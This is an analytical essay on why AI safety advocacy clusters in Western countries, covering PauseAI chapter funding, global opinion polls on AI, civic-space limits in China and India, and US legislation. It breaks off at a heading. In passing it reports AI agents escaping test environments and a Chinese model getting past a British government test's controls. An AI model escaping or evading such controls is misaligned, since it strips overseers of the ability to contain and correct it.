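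PauseAI's national chapters must now raise their own funds, which is likely to favour rich countries. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and its own payroll. When PauseAI UK appealed for funds in mid-2026, it had only about three months' money left and its page on a donation site had attracted no bids, but it had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months. PauseAI Kenya had raised less than half that amount since it began.

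PauseAI warned in June 2026 that its money would run out in October, and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. It is unclear whether it closed the gap. Its two strongest chapters were still active in November. The British chapter marched through London on 21 November, and Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* describes a march that the French chapter planned for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The other cities with protests announced for 14 November were all in the United States and Canada, apart from Marseille, where volunteers planned to hand out leaflets. Since the chapters raise money separately, their marches are weak evidence of the health of the central organisation, which is supposed to help start chapters in new countries.

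### Money and expertise for other AI work

Organisations that work on surveillance and discrimination also report shortages. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, surveyed organisations around the world about AI. Its report, *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, found that only 17% of respondents try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third have not started but would like to.

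Respondents described lack of money and lack of skilled staff as closely connected obstacles, since a group without funds can't hire a specialist. A Ugandan organisation said it could afford neither the expertise nor the trips to conferences where officials discuss AI. One Nigerian respondent described a severe shortage of people who could audit a company's system for bias, which left the group unable to challenge facial recognition credibly. Many Nigerian students take introductory AI safety courses, but a four-week course doesn't qualify anyone to analyse a police database. Money isn't the only obstacle, as 45% of respondents complained that organisations don't disclose when and how they use AI.

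Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India the funding shortage depends on what a group says. Verma said there is plenty of money for people who want to work with AI companies, help build a safety institute or advise the government on regulation, but that it disappears once they suggest that the police or the welfare system might not need AI at all.

Verma's complaint seems to class AI safety as comfortable work, though volunteers run AI Safety East Africa without a grant. But Verma is describing work that companies and governments welcome. A campaign to halt frontier AI also tells powerful people to stop, and would probably be turned away as well.

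### Trained people leave

Most of the paid posts are in a few Western cities, so people trained elsewhere tend to move there, as members of BAISH and ILINA have. The Brazilian researcher is another example, having managed a programme at the Oxford Internet Institute before mapping the field at home. A training programme can report each placement abroad to its donors as a success, even though the region loses a possible teacher.

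Respondents told CIVICUS that travel costs and strict visas keep groups from the Global South out of AI summits and the UN Dialogue, and that poor internet connections and expensive data limit remote participation. Visa rules may also encourage the most determined people to leave their countries permanently. Someone who can't easily fly in for three days may find it simpler to win one long fellowship, with a host who helps with the paperwork, and then look for a job nearby.

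Short training trips with an obligation to return are a cheap alternative. PauseAI Australia (2026), a chapter run entirely by volunteers, won its first grant, $5,000, to send people to PauseAI's September conference in London. In the end it planned to send one person, at a cost of about $3,000. The chapter promised to train its other volunteers within four weeks and to book at least ten meetings with members of parliament over the next six months.

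Habeeb Abdul's appeal for the fare from Nigeria to the same conference had drawn no offers. Two applications are weak evidence, and the Australians could cite meetings with more than 20 politicians. But they had paid their own costs to get that far. One volunteer gives the chapter AU$100 a week, which would be a large sum for a student in Abuja.

### Do donors simply fund where they expect influence?

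The locations of AI companies and governments could also explain the concentration. The leading Western AI companies are in California and London, and the governments with the most power over them are in Washington and London. A donor who had no personal ties to these places and cared only about preventing catastrophe might still spend most of their money there.

Some donors and campaigners reason this way. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues for protecting British institutions because Britain has built some of the strongest AI safety infrastructure in the world, including the AI Security Institute. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* recommended donating to the chapter partly because London is a hub for AI and government. A director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher who lobbies politicians, concedes that the same work would count for more in the United States.

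This explains why the United States and Britain come first, but it is less able to explain the places that come next. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced processors and memory that frontier models need, and Japan supplies materials and machines for making them. India hosted this year's AI summit. If donors had followed influence alone, they would probably have funded substantial groups in Taipei, Seoul, Tokyo and Delhi by now. China matters more than any of these, but it restricts foreign money and campaigning, so the shortage of groups there is weak evidence of what donors want.

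The locations of volunteer groups are also hard to explain by influence. Czechia and Serbia have PauseAI chapters despite having little influence over OpenAI, while Japan and South Korea have no chapters. Volunteers started the Czech and Serbian chapters without waiting for a donor to judge where influence lies. Friendship and short distances to meetings explain the pattern better.

Donors' estimates of influence also depend on whom they know. A grant-maker who often talks to congressional staff knows in some detail what $200,000 buys in Washington but has hardly any idea what it buys in Seoul. Records of failed applications would help to separate the two explanations. If Korean groups had applied and donors had judged them less influential than groups in Brussels, that would support the donors' own account. If hardly any had applied, or if they had applied with nobody to vouch for them,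 the networks would be the more likely cause. But public grant lists include only successful applicants.

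## Do people outside North America and Europe worry less about AI?

Polls find that people outside North America and Europe tend to be more positive about AI, which gives some support to the idea that campaign groups are scarce in Asia, Africa and Latin America because few people there are worried. If that is the reason, a donor who opened an office in Jakarta would be paying for something few Indonesians want. But the gap in attitudes is much smaller in surveys that include people with little or no internet access, and it does not predict well where campaigners have set up.

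### Optimism in Asia and the "worried West"

Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) concludes in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across the 37. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that an average of 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, so some people must have felt both. More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam thought AI would mostly make daily life better, as did over two-thirds in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. Only 36% of Americans agreed.

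Rich Western countries dominate Gallup's ranking of the countries most worried about AI. *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports figures of 74% in the United States, 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada and 63% in Britain. New Zealand, Ireland and Malta are also in the top eight. These percentages cover only people who had heard of AI, which excludes 19% of adults in the median country.

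Two other surveys found a similar pattern. Ipsos, a polling company, found in a 2026 survey of 32 countries that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

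### People who have never heard of AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, provides the best check on these results because it also questions people who have never heard of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people by phone in most of the richer countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Brazil.

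The interviewers first described AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. They then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. The table gives the results for ten of the countries, in percentages of all adults.

| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | No answer on feelings |
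|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 50 | 38 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 39 | 46 | 2 |
| Germany | 4 | 29 | 53 | 1 |
| Brazil | 30 | 48 | 37 | 5 |
| Mexico | 27 | 35 | 47 | 6 |
| Kenya | 49 | 31 | 43 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| India | 35 | 19 | 39 | 26 |
| Japan | 11 | 28 | 55 | 1 |
| South Korea | 21 | 16 | 61 | 1 |

In the median country in North America and Europe, 38% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 30% in the median country elsewhere. This eight-point gap is much smaller than Edelman's 55-point gap between China and the United States. Latin America hardly differs from Europe. Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans, and Argentines were as concerned as the British, at 39%. Kenyans were slightly more concerned than Germans. Most of the eight-point gap comes from Asia and the Middle East.

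India's figure is low partly because some people had no opinion. Among Indians who answered the question, 26% were mainly concerned, close to Germany's 29%. In Kenya, by contrast, 49% had heard nothing about AI but only 10% declined to answer, so at least 39% of adults said how they felt about something they had just heard described in a sentence. Such answers show very little about whether people would support or oppose a campaign.

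Pew Research Center repeated the question in more countries for *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), which compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 40% in the high-income group and 31% in the middle-income group. The share who were mainly excited was nearly the same, at 14% and 13%. The high-income group includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Chile, so this isn't quite a comparison between the West and everyone else.

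The two groups differed more on jobs. A median of 55% in the high-income countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 36% in the middle-income ones. In the middle-income countries, 34% said they weren't sure, which accounts for some of that gap.

### What online polls and questions about trust miss

Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries, and Ipsos also relies largely on online panels. In a country where many people rarely use the internet, an online panel will include too many city dwellers and graduates and hardly any elderly farmers.

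Online polling probably makes poorer countries look more optimistic about AI than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less concerned than others. In Greece, 20% of these users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. In Brazil, 32% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 or over. Pew's face-to-face interviews in Brazil found only 10% who were mainly excited, the same as in the United States, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Latin Americans are excited about AI. The Ipsos and Pew questions also differ, so the interviewing method may not explain the whole gap between their results.

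Surveys of young people can also have unrepresentative samples. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries and the United Kingdom. Respondents in the poorer countries were generally more hopeful about AI's effect on their work and social lives, although they also worried about their incomes and about how well AI handles their languages. But two-thirds of the sample used AI every day, compared with 23% of Americans in a Gallup survey, so the respondents were unusually frequent users.

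Trusting AI is also different from being unconcerned about it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the senior scientist at Gallup who wrote up its survey, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that Gallup's trust question was only about whether AI gives accurate information. A person might trust a chatbot's advice on fertiliser and still fear what an army could do with AI. Some people also expect AI to help their country without trusting its answers. In 35 of Gallup's 37 countries, more people thought AI would help their country than trusted its answers.

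People can be hopeful about AI and aware of its dangers. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people across the countries it surveyed have similar views about the risks. But about half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. A comparison of people in China and Germany by Philipp Brauner and colleagues also found specific worries alongside general optimism, though its samples were too small to represent either country. The simplest reading is that many people in poorer countries see much the same dangers but expect greater benefits.

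People in South Korea, a rich country, are among the most likely to predict that AI will destroy jobs and widen inequality, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). But they are among the least likely to say they are mainly concerned about AI, and 61% are equally concerned and excited.

Trust in government may matter more to a campaigner than trust in AI. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. People who trust officials to handle a problem have less reason to protest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, also finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most trusting of their own governments on AI. This could help explain the lack of campaigns in parts of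 Asia, but not in Latin America, where only 36% of Brazilians and 33% of Argentines trusted their country to regulate AI.

### Worry about losing control of AI

None of these questions measures demand for AI safety in the narrow sense. Someone concerned about AI "in daily life" may be thinking of a lost job, a fake video or a badly marked exam, and may never have considered whether AI could escape human control.

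Pollsters have seldom asked about extinction or catastrophic risk from AI outside a few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a compilation of surveys, has 13 questions on these risks, asked by only three polling organisations in ten countries. On average, 49% of respondents agreed with the concern. Another 12 questions, also asked in ten countries, covered superintelligence and loss of control, and 62% agreed. Gallup intends to ask its general questions in 140 countries.

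The closest thing to a global test is a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm unrelated to the American political group Public First Action. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Loss of human control was among the common fears, and people in rich countries were more pessimistic. Because eight of the 15 countries were rich, a fear could be common overall without being common in Nigeria or Vietnam. The poll is therefore modest evidence that this worry extends beyond the West, but it doesn't show that the worry is equally strong everywhere.

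### Concern and priority

People who say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks may never think about it otherwise. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting. Politicians usually respond to salience because it affects votes.

The public seems to pay little attention to AI in rich countries too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, says that AI barely appears in most polls that ask people to name the most important issues. It also says that AI is far behind inflation, immigration, jobs, health care and crime as an election issue, though its salience is rising fast. When people do talk about AI, they rank catastrophic risk somewhat below nearer-term harms. The head of CeSIA wants more money for advocacy, so has a reason to stress public apathy, but the British campaigners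 BlueDot interviewed described the same pattern.

By contrast, just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and great-power rivalry. The two findings may be compatible, because Public First asked about the next five years and appears to have offered AI development as one of the choices. People who wouldn't mention AI when asked about their country's current problems may still pick it from a list of possible future problems.

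The low priority voters give AI can't explain why London has campaigners and Jakarta doesn't, since voters in both places have more pressing worries. A campaign group needs very few people to start. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of British adults were mainly concerned about AI, yet by the start of that year PauseAI's British chapter had never brought 50 people to a protest. India has roughly a billion adults, so the 19% who were mainly concerned come to about 190 million people, compared with about 130 million in the United States. A city like Bengaluru must have plenty of people who would join a group if they knew of one.

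### Does worry lead to campaigns, or do campaigns lead to worry?

Countries where more people worry about AI do not seem much more likely to have advocacy groups, though PauseAI's chapters allow only a rough test. Ten of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey had a PauseAI chapter leader in early 2026. The median share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI was 37% in those ten countries and 33% in the other 15, a small difference for so few countries. There are also large exceptions. About half of adults in Italy, Greece and Brazil were mainly concerned, but none of those countries had a chapter leader. Germany, Sweden and Nigeria each had one, though only 29%, 31% and 24% of their adults were mainly concerned.

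South Korea fits the demand explanation best, since it has the lowest concern of the 25 countries and no chapter. But Japan's level of concern is almost the same as Germany's, and only Germany has a chapter.

Advocates, and the journalists who quote them, could also be causing some of the worry. Gault points out that Americans have spent months hearing from company insiders that AI could kill everyone, and reading about AI agents that broke out of their test environments. Edward Lim, the Vietnam director of a start-up programme connected to the National University of Singapore, told Cave that reports of rogue agents seemed to be raising concern in Singapore. He said people in Vietnam, where workers still compete with AI on cost, remained mostly excited.

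Campaigners can't have created Americans' worry about AI by talking to people one at a time. The CeSIA essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla on long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective forms of persuasion that researchers have tested. Ten minutes of conversation changed attitudes only slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations, so the roughly 60 full-time advocates in the United States could have had almost no effect on national opinion this way. News coverage reaches far more people. Research by McCombs and Shaw suggests that an issue becomes a public priority after it has appeared many times, in several places and from different sources. A few campaigners who supply journalists with experts and stories could therefore have some effect, though the companies' own warnings and accidents have probably had more.

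Hearing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried, at least within a single country. Among Germans in Pew's 2026 survey, 26% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In the United States, Gallup found that 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. Diego-Rosell told Gault that it isn't clear whether using AI calms people or calm people are more willing to use it.

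In about half of the countries in Pew's 2026 survey, however, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to destroy jobs. Reading about AI every day may therefore replace a vague fear of the technology with a specific one, depending on what people read.

Opinion can also change quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of people who were mainly concerned rose by nine points in Sweden and eight in Poland within a year. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, it rose from 40% to 55% in two years. National culture changes more slowly, so today's optimism in Vietnam or Nigeria may not be a lasting trait. Circumstances can matter too. Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where Gallup found that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones, and Diego-Rosell suspects that people who already live with a lot of stress may react to a new technology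 with the same unease.

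## How do limits on campaigning shape AI safety work in China and elsewhere?

China builds some of the world's most capable AI models, and its leaders talk openly about the danger of losing control of AI. But China has no equivalent of PauseAI, and starting one would be dangerous. CIVICUS Monitor's *Asia Pacific* gives China 10 points out of 100 for civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and speak. It also reports that Peng Lifa, who protested alone in October 2022 against Covid lockdowns and Xi Jinping's rule, was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2025.

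Asking for safer AI is much milder than attacking Xi, but the political scientist Kyle Chan thinks China's leaders would still dislike any mass movement on the subject. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers worry less about extinction than about AI causing social instability, or even a movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party. Officials with these worries would probably see a large street campaign about AI as one of the dangers they are supposed to prevent.

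### Who may fund and run a group in China

China's law on overseas non-profits took effect on 1 January 2017. It covers foundations, think tanks and similar bodies set up outside mainland China, and gives them two legal ways to operate. They can open an office if they find a Chinese government body to sponsor them and then register with the police. Or they can run a temporary project of up to a year through a Chinese partner, such as a state institute, which files the plans with the police.

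Even a registered group may not take part in political activity, raise money in mainland China or, in general, recruit members there. A group that has neither registered nor filed its plans may not pay anyone in China to work on its behalf, and Chinese citizens and organisations may not accept its money for that purpose.

PauseAI would need a Chinese organization to vouch for it before it could pay a volunteer in Chengdu €175 a month, as it planned to do for volunteers elsewhere. Even then, it couldn't lobby, collect donations or sign up members, which is most of what a PauseAI chapter does. If it paid the volunteer without completing the paperwork, the volunteer would break the law by accepting the money.

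Foreign academics can work with Chinese partners much more easily than foreign campaigners can, because the law leaves exchanges between universities, and between scientific research institutes, to separate rules.

Chinese donors haven't filled the gap. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* explains that the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the party's leadership and steers money towards approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Many Chinese non-profits once got 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years of the law on overseas groups, they got about that share from domestic sources.

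A ChinaTalk article concludes that independent AI safety work in China is held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of belief in AI risk, and that worrying about the risk there is "more of a hobby" than a career. It estimates that Western donors spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, and says Beijing probably wouldn't let much of that money in even if it were fully convinced the work was needed. However, the two shortages are hard to separate, because the state decides which beliefs can attract funding.

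### The experts who speak instead

Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, is the best-known Chinese organisation that specialises in severe AI risks. It keeps a database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier models and publishes English-language reports on China's policies. Its founder, Brian Tse, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

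China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is less reassuring, arguing that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document on AI *anquan* may cover rogue AI, hacking and political content. Both views could be right, since scientists may agree about how an AI system could escape control while the state uses *anquan* to mean keeping order.

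The largest institutions that work on AI safety in China are part of the state or depend on it. They include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the government think tank CAICT, and Shanghai AI Lab, which accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database. None of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab also builds its own language models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes national AI safety standards. Zhou understands the technology, but his role also means that an AI developer helps set the rules for its own industry.

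The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network with no staff that represents Chinese experts in international talks. Its members work at institutions such as Tsinghua University and CAICT and can talk to foreign governments with some authority, but they don't lead an organisation that could oppose the Chinese government.

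Chinese scientists also sign joint warnings with foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, has signed alongside the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval.

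Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses several of these routes. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a study for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run organisation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba, Tencent and several state institutes.

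Zeng has also addressed the general public in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation published in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper (Peng and Zeng, 2026). It reaches people who would never read a technical paper, but readers who are alarmed by it have no group to join.

### How loss of control entered official documents

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has covered loss of control since its first version, in September 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the framework's drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "trusted application, preventing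 loss of control" a governance principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

The next version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee believes AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and asks whether AI could develop beyond human foresight and control. The new version adds a long appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. But the committee still calls promoting innovation the first priority.

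The framework is guidance, and companies can't be fined just for ignoring it. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reposted television interview. A May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

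China's 2025 national emergency plan also puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* takes this as a sign that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That inference may be too strong, because governments plan for many emergencies they consider unlikely.

The strongest official warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter online version published eleven days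 later, repeats the warning, so the editors presumably stand by it.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that judgement but adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The survival warning is a single sentence in a long essay that also discusses deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan wants red lines, better monitoring and international cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, but the essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

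### What insiders can and cannot achieve

In China, a scientist who persuades the right committee can get a warning into a national document without first winning over voters or holding demonstrations. In Brussels, by contrast, a Belgian politician who agreed with PauseAI still wanted to see more public support. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese policy went from treating loss of control over AI as a remote scenario to naming it in a principle, and then to addressing it in rules for AI agents.

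It is hard to know how much of this the scientists caused, because officials also had incidents to learn from, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A month later, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British government test.

Insiders may also have helped make AI safety a respectable subject in diplomacy. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

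Experts inside the system find it much harder to challenge the state's priority on development. Lee writes that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown that September, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". According to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), the same ministry said on 15 September that countries should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". So the government accepts the danger but rejects a slowdown as the remedy. A Chinese scientist who publicly demanded a pause would be supporting a proposal that state media treat as a foreign plot.

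Chinese leaders came to take climate policy seriously for their own reasons. From this, Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that AI safety also has to look like a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. If so, a campaign run from London could do harm in Beijing even if it were legal.

It is also hard to pursue unfashionable ideas in state institutes. According to ChinaTalk, many ideas about AI risk that are now fairly mainstream still sounded like science fiction in 2019. In the United States, a graduate could join a small non-profit and work on such an idea for years before any government took an interest. A Chinese researcher usually needs an institution that already considers the subject worthwhile.

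Outsiders in China also have little power to make regulators enforce their own rules. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites a 2025 report on Chinese AI safety that calls enforcement "selective and uneven". Experts can evidently publish such criticism, but they can't organise a boycott or a petition if nothing changes.

*New tech, new rules* (Davidson, 2026) describes activists in Hong Kong who keep going under heavy surveillance by using humour, coded language, rotating organisers and groups that dissolve and reappear. These tactics protect people, but they are poorly suited to a campaign for an AI treaty, which needs a public name, a spokesperson and a demand that everyone can understand.

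### India's law on foreign money

India allows much more campaigning than China, but it controls foreign donations tightly. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, an organisation with a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme needs approval from the Home Ministry before it accepts money from a foreign source. Foreign sources include overseas foundations, most foreign companies and foreign citizens.

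An organisation can get approval through full registration, which lasts five years. To qualify, it must normally have existed for three years and spent at least 1.5 million rupees (roughly $16,000) on its work in that time. A younger group can instead ask for permission to receive a specific sum from a named donor for a specific purpose.

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act bars some recipients from taking foreign donations, including political parties, election candidates, legislators, judges, journalists, news publishers and organisations that the government classes as political. The government's rules once extended this last category to groups that regularly used strikes or road blockades for public causes, but in 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed it to groups connected with party politics. On paper, an Indian AI safety group could hold a march without losing its right to foreign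 grants.

In 2020 Parliament also barred organisations from passing foreign money on to other Indian organisations, and capped the share they may spend on administration at 20%.

These conditions are awkward for a field made up largely of small, new groups. If an American foundation wanted to give a year-old group in Bengaluru $77,000, the sum that started AI Safety Argentina, the group would have to wait for the ministry to approve that particular grant. The foundation could instead fund an established Indian institute, but the institute couldn't divide the money among student groups in Pune and Chennai. A volunteer chapter that ran on about €5,000, as PauseAI Kenya did, would probably never spend enough to qualify for registration.

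A group can avoid the Act by raising money from Indian citizens or charging normal fees for courses. A reading group that takes no foreign donations isn't affected. But rich Western donors supply most of the money for AI safety, so the Act is a bigger obstacle for this field than for a cause that many Indians already donate to.

The ministry can also cancel a registration, which gives organisations a reason to be cautious. The Centre for Policy Research, one of Delhi's best-known think tanks, lost its registration in January 2024. Disha Verma, the policy expert who described India's funding shortage to CIVICUS, said Indians take so much national pride in AI that questioning it can seem "anti-national". An AI safety group that wants India to stop building large models might have this problem, but one that helps the government test models is unlikely to.

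India's law mostly restricts where a campaign gets its money, while China's law on overseas groups also restricts what they campaign for and whom they may recruit. Indian residents have protested against data centres without seeking Home Ministry approval, and a domestic movement against frontier AI could start in the same way.

### Civic space by region

CIVICUS Monitor uses four sources of evidence to rate each country as open, narrowed, obstructed, repressed or closed. Its *In Numbers*, from December 2025, rates 39 countries and territories as open and 83 as repressed or closed. About 73% of the world's people live in those 83.

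More than 85% of people in Asia and the Pacific live in countries rated repressed or closed (CIVICUS Monitor, 2025), as do over 80% of people in sub-Saharan Africa (CIVICUS, 2025). Of the 50 sub-Saharan countries rated, 44 are obstructed or worse, according to Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa*.

In the same edition, CIVICUS Monitor also downgraded several Western countries. The United States, France, Germany and Italy moved to "obstructed", as did Argentina, and Serbia moved to "repressed". Each rating covers a whole country and all subjects, so it can't show how police would treat a small protest about AI.

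### How much do these limits explain?

The table compares civic space with AI safety work in ten places in Asia and the Pacific.

| Place | Score out of 100 | Rating | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 88 | Open | Government institute, small study group |
| Taiwan | 88 | Open | No PauseAI chapter |
| Australia | 80 | Narrowed | PauseAI chapter, lobbying group |
| South Korea | 73 | Narrowed | Government institute |
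| Indonesia | 42 | Obstructed | No PauseAI chapter |
| Philippines | 38 | Repressed | Community group |
| India | 30 | Repressed | Government institute, many student researchers |
| Singapore | 30 | Repressed | Fellowship for experienced researchers |
| Vietnam | 13 | Closed | Bilingual website |
| China | 10 | Closed | State institutes, Concordia AI |

Limits on civic space seem to affect the kind of AI safety work more than the amount. Singapore and Vietnam both have active AI safety groups despite scoring low on civic space, but neither has a protest group. Research and teaching can grow in places where campaigning would be risky.

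But freedom to campaign doesn't always lead to campaigns. Japan and Taiwan are the only places in Asia rated open, and neither has a PauseAI chapter. Brazil and South Africa don't have one either, though they are rated obstructed, the same as the United States, France and Germany. Brazilians can campaign on AI, and CIVICUS credits civil-society groups there with defeating a weak AI bill that industry favoured. Lawmakers are now considering a more comprehensive one.

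Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, South Africa and South Korea have nearly 800 million people between them. All six are rated at least as highly as the United States, but none had a PauseAI chapter leader in early 2026. Indonesia's rating may be too high, since police detained more than 3,000 people during protests in August 2025. The other five still have about 500 million people, so the law can't be the main reason campaigns are missing there. Legal limits are probably the main reason in China, while in India they mostly make it harder for foreign donors to help.

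PauseAI has also started chapters in Serbia, Kenya and Nigeria, which have worse ratings and are all in the repressed band. PauseAI Kenya began eight months after the tax protests and internet shutdown of June 2024. Those protesters directly threatened Kenya's leaders, but a campaign against AI companies in California does not. A government that locks up its critics may therefore have little interest in a few volunteers campaigning about superintelligence.

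## Does it matter where the advocates are?

Only a few companies build frontier models, and only a few governments can make those companies follow a rule. An advocate who helps change one American law might therefore protect Kenyans better than an advocate who changes ten Kenyan laws. This is the main argument for keeping AI safety advocates in a handful of Western capitals. People who want to spread the work more widely have several replies, some stronger than others.

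### The argument from leverage

Frontier companies mostly decide for themselves what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards, as Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. Governments still control the markets, infrastructure, and supplies the companies depend on, but some have far more of this power than others. The United States can order a company in San Francisco to stop training a model, while Ghana can at most keep the finished product out of the country.

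The US Congress could restrict American AI companies in ways that lawmakers in Nairobi or Brasília could not. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do so on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop companies from training any system that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. It would also ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

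The politics in Washington are also more favourable than they were. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He can veto a ban, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The US government's power over the companies matters less if it refuses to use it, so American advocates may have to wait until 2029 for the largest gains.

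### ControlAI in London, Ottawa and Washington

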